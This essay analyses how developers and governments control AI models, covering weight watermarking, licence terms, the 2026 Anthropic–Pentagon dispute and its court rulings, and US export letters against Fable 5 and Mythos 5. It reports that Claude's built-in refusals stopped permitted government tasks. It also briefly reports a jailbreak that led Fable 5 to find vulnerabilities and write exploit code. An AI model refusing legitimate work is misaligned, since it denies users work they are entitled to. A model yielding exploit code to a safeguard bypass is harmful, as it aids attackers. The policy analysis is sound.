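A developer can watermark the weights before release so that it can later identify copies. It makes small changes to the weights that form a hidden pattern but barely affect the model's performance, and keeps a record of the pattern. If it later finds a model it suspects is a copy, it can test for the pattern. Some watermarks remain detectable after the model has been modified. A developer that gives weights to a few partners could in principle put a different mark in each partner's copy. If the weights leaked, the developer could use the mark to identify whose copy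 they came from, but not whether that partner leaked them on purpose or was hacked.

Other tests need no preparation and compare two sets of weights to infer whether one model descends from the other. Researchers have proposed using such tests to arrange the models on public sites in a searchable family tree. A platform with such a tree could find the relatives of a model it had removed, much as GitHub could find the forks of the LLaMA project. It could also check the licence of a derivative whose uploader had not named the parent.

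According to Tse and colleagues, people can defeat both watermarks and tests of descent with some effort, so a negative result doesn't rule out copying. A positive result is more useful because it can support a takedown notice or a lawsuit, and it makes anonymous misuse riskier for anyone who might later have to explain where a model came from.

These tests don't stop a copy from running, and they require the suspected copy's weights. Those are easy to get from a public site but not from a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. For such cases, researchers are working on signals in a model's output that a developer could detect by using the service. These signals are harder to maintain once other people have the weights and can change them. The developer also can't test a copy that someone uses privately without publishing the files or the output.

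## What can a purchase contract control?

A developer that sells a model under a signed contract knows who will hold the weights and can negotiate limits, inspections and damages with that customer. But when the customer runs the model on its own machines, the developer can check compliance with only some of those limits. A powerful customer may also refuse limits, as the US military did in a dispute with Anthropic that led to conflicting rulings from two federal courts in 2026.

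### What a signature adds

Someone who clicks through a download gate can type any name. But before signing a contract, a supplier can look up the buyer's company, confirm that the signer has the authority to bind it, and find out whether it could pay damages.

A signed contract is also easier to defend in court than click-through terms, as the X ruling suggested. Having each customer promise secrecy helps the supplier protect the weights as a trade secret.

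A negotiated licence can also set more precise terms than a public one. A public licence has to suit everyone, so it tends to forbid broad categories such as fraud. A negotiated licence can name the forty employees who may use the model, the two data centres where it may run and the one product it may support. A copy in a third data centre would clearly breach those terms, whereas people could argue at length about whether an advertisement is deceptive under a public licence.

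The parties can also agree in advance on the sum owed for a breach, so the supplier doesn't have to prove its loss later. US courts generally enforce such a sum if it was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to measure, but they refuse if it is really a penalty.

Agreed damages deter a customer only if the supplier has some chance of discovering the breach. Suppose the contract sets damages of $500,000 for an unauthorised copy, and a customer would save $200,000 by making one instead of buying a second licence. If the supplier would discover one such copy in ten, the expected cost of cheating is $50,000, so the customer still comes out ahead. Audits that raise the chance to one in two would raise the expected cost to $250,000, which is more than the customer would save. The supplier can't just multiply the damages by ten, because a court might then treat them as a penalty.

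### A licence for the customer's own servers

Companies usually keep negotiated model licences confidential. OpenAI's research agreement for GPT-2 is a partial exception, since OpenAI published a summary, but it covered research partners, not paying customers. As an invented commercial example, an insurance company licenses a model's weights to summarise claims on its own servers. The supplier could check some of the terms and would have to trust the insurer about others:

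| Clause | What the supplier can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Only the insurer may use the model, not its sister companies | The identity of the company that signed | That employees don't share access |
| The model may run only in two named data centres | The servers there, during an inspection | That no copy runs anywhere else |
| The insurer may use the model only to summarise claims | Products that the insurer sells or describes publicly | What staff do with it internally |
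| The insurer may not remove the safeguards | The behaviour of the version an auditor sees | That staff use the same version |
| The insurer must report its usage every quarter | Whether the report arrives and agrees with other records | Figures that only the insurer records |
| The insurer must delete every copy when the licence ends | A certificate of deletion signed by a senior employee | That no backup remains |

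An audit clause helps with several of these terms because it requires the insurer to open its records and machines to an inspector. But the inspector sees only the machines the insurer discloses. The insurer also has to protect its policyholders' medical details, so it might reasonably insist on an independent auditor, advance notice and no access to prompts, each of which makes a breach easier to hide.

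Deletion is the hardest term to check because an inspector can't prove that no copies remain. Requiring a named person to certify deletion at least gives that person a reason to look for backups before signing.

Some clauses give the customer a reason to comply even when nobody is checking. Suppliers of proprietary models often promise to cover the customer's costs if a third party sues for copyright infringement. According to Legaltech News' *Open Source AI Versus Proprietary AI Models*, a supplier may make this indemnity depend on the customer leaving the content filters on. A customer that switches off the filters then risks having to cover those costs itself. The supplier can investigate when the customer claims the indemnity, so it doesn't have to catch the breach when it happens.

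Free open-weight models generally come without this protection. DeepSeek R1's MIT licence, for example, disclaims all warranties, including any that the model doesn't infringe someone's rights. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* adds that a company running a model itself takes over the work of securing it, monitoring its use and filtering its outputs. A negotiated licence can return some of that work to the supplier, but only if the buyer pays for it and gives the supplier enough access to do it.

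The customer also has to trust the supplier, especially with a hosted model. Legaltech News points out that a supplier can arguably keep a customer's data confidential while training on it, so a promise of confidentiality may not be enough, and the customer needs a separate ban on training. If the customer runs the weights itself, its data never leaves its own machines and it doesn't need to rely on such a promise, but the supplier has to trust it with the weights.

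Like click-through terms, a signed contract binds only the parties to it. If an employee of the insurer leaks the weights, the supplier can sue the insurer. The supplier may have only a trade secret claim against people who download the leaked weights, and only if they knew the files were stolen. That claim becomes much less useful once the weights are widely available.

### What governments ask of suppliers

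US agencies often buy commercial software under the seller's usual licence, as long as its terms fit federal law and the agency's needs. Since 2025 the government has increasingly added its own terms.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and requires them to test and monitor systems that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI. Contracts must bar suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also guard against dependence on one supplier, for instance by ensuring they can move their data elsewhere. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems, so they don't determine what the military may do on a classified network.

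A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025 to carry out an executive order against "woke AI". It tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Suppliers have to provide documentation about the model, their acceptable use policy and a way for users to report bad outputs. The executive order tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding the model's weights. An agency can test the model's answers to a fixed set of questions, but it may be hard to agree on which answers are neutral. The supplier carries much of the risk of a disagreement, because the order makes it pay for removing the model if the agency ends the contract over a violation.

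In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the government, proposed adding a clause to its standing contracts that would require suppliers to let the government use their AI for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic had just ended over the same demand, which the clause would extend to civilian purchasing.

A group of public buyers and experts supported by the European Commission updated the European model clauses in March 2025 to match the EU's AI Act. The clauses are optional for public bodies and come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow human oversight and cooperate with audits. It leaves ordinary matters such as payment and liability to the rest of the contract.

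Under the European clauses, the contract describes what the public body is buying the system for, and the supplier's duties relate to that purpose. A council that buys a model to sort parking appeals and later wants it to detect benefit fraud would have to reconsider the risks. A contract that allows any lawful use gives the buyer more freedom, but the supplier has to prepare for uses that nobody has described to it. The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so Europe has not tested its approach on the kind of buyer that Anthropic faced.

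### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used special versions named Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

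Anthropic had already relaxed its usual rules for the military. By January 2026 its military usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system can select and attack targets without a person's decision.

Anthropic could not enforce either ban. Once it had delivered a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. The California court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

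In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the next few months exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

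Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defence, to make Anthropic supply the model without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

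Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

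The government's actions affected Anthropic's business beyond the lost contract. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about them, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products could allow sabotage, but they differ in ways that matter here:

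| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the supplier | The law does not set out advance notice to the supplier | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026 |

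The early decisions conflicted. On March 26 the California court blocked the government's measures while the case continued. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges compared one company's "relatively contained risk of financial harm" with judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. According to MeriTalk, the result was that Anthropic could not supply the Pentagon and contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work, but other agencies could still buy it and contractors could use it in their other work.

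In August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition of a supply chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

Lin relied heavily on the fact that Anthropic couldn't reach a deployed model. Michael had warned, in the memorandum justifying the designation, that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later gave up most of this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly change a future model before delivery. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model before use, and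 that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss such a change.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The restrictions Anthropic trains into its models had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, so the Pentagon couldn't be sure the model would perform as needed.

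The California court had considered similar evidence and found it weak. One set of refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute about the operation arose from a remark an Anthropic executive made to a software supplier, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. This makes deliberate sabotage seem unlikely, but the refusals still support the more modest point that a supplier's training choices can interfere with legitimate government work.

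The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), observed that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company turned down a contract term. Lin answered a similar government argument by pointing out that the two bans had also been in place for years, and that trouble began when the disagreement became public.

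The timing can't settle this, because Amodei refused the term and made a public criticism in the same statement, on February 26. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier supports Katsas's view, because Hegseth demanded a contract term, not silence. Michael's memorandum supports Lin's view, because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation.

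Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the September ruling because she thought the law didn't authorise the exclusion. At the hearing in May she had called it "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Courthouse News. Much depends on how broadly judges read the law's definition, which covers sabotage and malicious changes but also anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for basing key parts of its reading on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe different threats.

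On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required. The majority had found that the Pentagon informed the company promptly and then let it contest the decision. The Pentagon reconsidered but reaffirmed the designation on June 3 (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026).

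By November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion from Pentagon work stands until the court acts.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

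The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and that a company nobody elected shouldn't be able to overrule them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

A further, practical argument is that a commander can't stop mid-operation to ask a company's lawyers what a clause means. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to phone the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the bans. Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

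Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the ban on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough, given how serious a mistake would be. For the surveillance ban, he argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law wasn't written to cover, so a lawful use could still do great harm. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

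The reliability argument seems easier to defend in a contract. Sellers often warn that a product isn't suitable for some purpose, and the two sides could agree to lift the ban if a later model passed certain tests. The surveillance argument is about what the law should be, and Congress has a better claim than a company to decide that. But Congress may take years to act, and in the meantime a company can reasonably refuse to sell its product for a purpose it objects to. An "all lawful uses" term also gives the supplier less assurance when the use is secret, because outsiders may never be able to challenge its legality in court.

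None of this requires the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin agreed that it could choose any supplier, and Hegseth had told Amodei that there were many others. It is harder to say whether the government may also stop its contractors from using a product in their military work because the seller wouldn't agree to a term. If it may, a supplier that asks for a restriction risks losing those contractors' military business as well as the government sale.

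Anthropic and the Pentagon fought hard over bans that Anthropic couldn't enforce or even monitor. If the Pentagon had planned to ignore the bans, it could have signed the contract, and Anthropic might never have found out. The Pentagon's refusal suggests that it expected its own lawyers and contractors to take the bans seriously. A contract can therefore restrain a buyer that follows rules even when the supplier can't monitor it, but such a buyer also has good reason to reject terms it doesn't want to follow.

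### What the dispute means for other suppliers

The government still wanted Anthropic's newer technology. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that while the government defended the designation in court, it was working out how to use the company's Mythos model against cyber threats. A supplier with a product that few others can match may keep some bargaining power even after such a punishment. Smaller suppliers probably couldn't survive the loss of so many customers for long.

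Contractors have to decide what to do before the litigation ends. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. The ruling doesn't require that for work unrelated to the Pentagon, but a contractor may find it simpler than keeping Claude out of only some projects. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain about what could count as one.

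The September ruling also makes it harder for a supplier to enforce its contract through technology. A supplier that can't monitor a classified network could instead train the model to refuse forbidden tasks. But the D.C. Circuit treated restrictions inside the model as part of the security risk. A supplier to the Pentagon could try to reduce that risk by listing every built-in refusal in the contract and letting the military test for them before deployment. That would address the concern about hidden restrictions, but not the objection to having any restrictions.

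## How do governments restrict who may receive a model?

A government can stop a developer from giving a model to certain people, mainly by requiring an export licence. In January 2025 the United States created an export control for model weights, which it never enforced and formally repealed in November 2026. But in June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off two hosted models for every customer. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI offered a new model to a small group first.

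### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It sorts these items into numbered categories. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the category, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS can approve an application, refuse it or attach conditions. Most American exports don't need a licence.

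US law can treat sharing information within the country as an export. If an engineer in California shows controlled technical plans to an Indian colleague in the next office, the law treats this as an export to India, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A rule that covered only shipments would miss the knowledge the colleague could take home. US citizens, permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign persons, so the rule doesn't cover sharing with them. The rule applies to technology and source code, which people can learn from, but not to machines. A foreign employee may be allowed to operate a controlled machine but not to study its design.

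The government's 2026 letters also use the related terms "reexport", which means sending an item from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfer", which means changing an item's user or use within one foreign country.

The rules don't cover information that is already published, meaning that the public can get it and share it without restriction. A model probably counts as published if anyone can download it after one click and its licence allows redistribution. Meta's first LLaMA model probably didn't count when it was released, because only approved researchers could get it.

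### Category 4E091

The Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created an export-control category, 4E091, for model weights.

The category covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that few models, if any, had reached by then. A developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of such a model abroad, with an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. A clause reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States, depending on the origin of the equipment used. Without this clause, a company could have avoided the control by training its model in a foreign data centre.

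The control exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, so it would have loosened as open models improved. A developer would have needed a licence to send a large model privately to one company in Brazil, but could have posted the same files online for anyone to download without a licence. BIS had some reason for the exemption, since a licence does little to control a file that anyone can already copy. Few developers would have published their most valuable product just to avoid applying for a licence.

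The rule never took effect in practice. Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025. According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Commerce Department announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had told his enforcement staff to ignore the rule.

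The control then stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally repealed it on November 19, 2026, in a notice about chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026; 91 FR 74970). The notice confirms that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions the notice removed. So the United States no longer has a standing category for model weights, but BIS can still write to individual companies, as it did to Anthropic.

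### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In a letter that Anthropic received on June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it now needed a licence to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, anywhere, including foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Project Glasswing partners three days earlier. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions were to last "until further notice".

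Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, it was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. BIS uses such a letter to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for something the published rules don't restrict, and the requirement takes effect at once, without a public consultation. BIS used one in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China, a few weeks before it published general rules.

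To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in and so could not block only foreigners. Its other models stayed available. An IP address gives a rough location, but it can't distinguish a Canadian in Chicago from an American there. If an American bank had built Fable 5 into an internal tool, Anthropic would have seen only the bank's account, not the citizenship of the employee using the tool.

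Access came back in steps:

| From | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Glasswing partners | The public |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Organisations on a list approved by the government | No customers |
| July 1 | A set of US organisations, with talks about adding more | The public, worldwide |

The June 26 list was an annex to a second letter from Lutnick. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes Anthropic describing the listed groups as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, the letter also let foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic use the model. This made the restriction practical, because Anthropic couldn't check each user's passport but could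 check whether an organisation was on the list.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, but not all of Mythos 5's earlier users regained access. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was coordinating with the government to extend access to its remaining domestic and international partners. The company no longer needed a licence to give these partners access, but it was still consulting the government about which ones to include.

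### The evidence behind the order

The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a user who fully bypassed the safeguards would have had the hacking abilities that Anthropic was keeping for vetted partners.

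Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

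If those tests are right, foreign hackers could still get elsewhere whatever the order denied them. However, the comparison comes from Anthropic's own account, and the company had an interest in that result. According to the same account, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, tried both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong, which fits poorly with the shutdown.

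The government could still have worried about the technique, since a method that unlocks a harmless task may soon help somebody find one that unlocks a dangerous task. Officials had little time to find out whether this would happen. That could justify a short pause while both sides checked the report. It is a weaker reason for a worldwide order with no end date, especially as Anthropic could change its safeguards without recalling the model.

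Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. The order therefore gave the government influence over Anthropic, even though the company had called the order a misunderstanding.

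Anthropic didn't dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each jailbreak on four measures: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale would help officials decide when to act, but they would still need independent tests to trust a developer's scores.

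Critics outside the company mostly objected to the process. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had first requested a voluntary fix, what technical evidence it had, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

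Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but saw in the episode "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", Paubox reports. He pointed out that the same bureau had a permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China. The order also kept Mythos 5 for two weeks from defenders who had been using it to find security flaws. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that allied countries had lost cyber capabilities when the models became unavailable.

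### Is hosted access an export?

Export law mostly covers transfers of goods and information. Sending model weights abroad transfers information. When someone abroad uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the server and the user receives only the model's answers. In Shevlane's terms, the user gets the tool without the information inside it.

The most detailed legal analysis comes from Mayer Brown. The department relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown found several difficulties with this:

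- BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website.
- A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have it.
- The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter didn't identify any such item.
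- The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia. The letter covered every foreign person in the world.

The section on emerging technologies includes a process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public, and the House members also asked whether the department had followed it.

The government's case is stronger if it concerns the model's outputs. If a user in another country gets working attack code from a hosted model, the code has crossed a border, and sending it could require a licence whether a person or a model wrote it. Mayer Brown suggests reading the order narrowly, as a response to BIS's worry about offensive cyber outputs rather than a claim of power over AI models in general. But that reading would support a rule about particular outputs more easily than a ban on all use, since most of Fable 5's answers had nothing to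 do with hacking.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 because it had lost access to Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a federal court in Washington to throw out the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. Whether the order was lawful is therefore still unsettled, and another developer that received such a letter would have little legal guidance.

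BIS took a more conventional approach in its November rule, which restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. The rule requires a licence for the chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to such companies, but it doesn't treat remote use itself as an export. If a data centre takes on those customers later, its owner needs a licence for the change of use. BIS clearly has authority over the physical chips, but its authority over a hosted model that never leaves an American server is less clear.

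### Voluntary review before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a gentler approach. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives its text. The order told agencies to design a voluntary system within 60 days, in roughly this sequence:

1. The government runs classified tests of a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether they are strong enough to make it a "covered frontier model".
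2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The 30-day period ends with the release to trusted partners, not the public release. If a developer gave the government a model on September 1, partners could have it by October 1, but the order doesn't say how long they should have it to themselves. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

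The order also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. The letter to Anthropic didn't formally contradict this, because it relied on other laws and the order didn't change agencies' existing powers. But a developer thinking of declining a voluntary review now knows that the government may use those powers.

OpenAI went through something like this review before the system existed. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners. Mayer Brown quotes an announcement by an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, which said it had shown the government its models' capabilities and, at the government's request, was starting with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Semafor called the partners "government-approved", a stronger claim, since a company can share a list without giving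 anyone a veto over it. OpenAI described the restriction as a short-term step and expected to offer the models more widely within weeks.

On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI were each offering their newest restricted model to a list of organisations known to the government, Anthropic under a licence requirement and OpenAI because it had agreed to a request. The difference would matter if the government wanted to remove a partner. Anthropic could have been prosecuted for serving an organisation that wasn't on its list, while OpenAI apparently risked only a worse relationship with the government or a letter like Anthropic's.

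The administration finished designing the voluntary system in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but didn't publish the design. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the system covered, who had access to the document, and whether a developer in the system could also share its model with foreign governments. He called the voluntary system "de facto" licensing.

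The government has a reason to keep the tests secret, because they could show attackers which abilities it considers most dangerous, but that doesn't explain why it withholds the review procedure. Stan (2026) complains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the rules. Secrecy is a particular problem for a small developer, which may not know whether its next model needs a review until it has planned the release.

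### Open weights and where controls can reach

A review before release matters more for open weights, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. But existing export controls mostly do not apply to them, since published information is exempt. The United States could change this by requiring a licence before publication. It could also restrict the use of foreign models at home. Senator Hawley proposed a similar restriction in January 2025, in a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China. The bill could have made it illegal to download DeepSeek's weights.

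The argument for requiring a licence before publication is that no later control can replace it. If a model could help an amateur shut down a power grid, a government would have to prevent its publication or accept the risk of such attacks. But a US licence requirement binds only developers within reach of US law. In January 2025 the United States put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on a list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. That didn't stop the company from publishing GLM-5.3 in August 2026. If only American developers need permission to publish, users who want open weights may choose Chinese models, which will also be available to attackers.

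Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right "chokepoints". A government has several places to try:

| Where | What a government could require | Who could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, before publication | A licence or a safety review | Developers in other countries |
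| Sites that host models | Removal, or blocking of some countries | Anyone with a copy or a VPN |
| Cloud companies | Checks on customers who run powerful models | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Chip exporters and data centres | A licence for large amounts of computing power | Users of models that need few chips |

The November rule on chips shows both the strength and the limits of the last of these. Its threshold for a data centre is 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a typical rate for training, 760 of them would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so a Chinese company that stayed below the threshold could not train a very large model there in a reasonable time.

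It could still run a model that somebody else had published. A reduced-precision version of Llama 3.1 405B needs eight H100s, so the same chips could run about 95 copies at once. Chip controls can therefore slow the training of new models abroad and limit services with very many users, but they do little to stop a small group from using weights that are already public.

### Are weights speech?

Requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise a free speech question under the US First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish.

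The closest precedent concerns encryption software. In the 1990s, US export rules required a licence to publish strong encryption code online. Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court after writing an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that source code could be protected speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

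Weights differ from source code, which people write and can read. Nobody writes the individual numbers in a large model or learns much by reading them. This weakens a developer's claim to copyright in weights, and it may also weaken the claim that they are speech. But researchers study weights to find out how models work, and a developer that publishes them is sharing the results of research.

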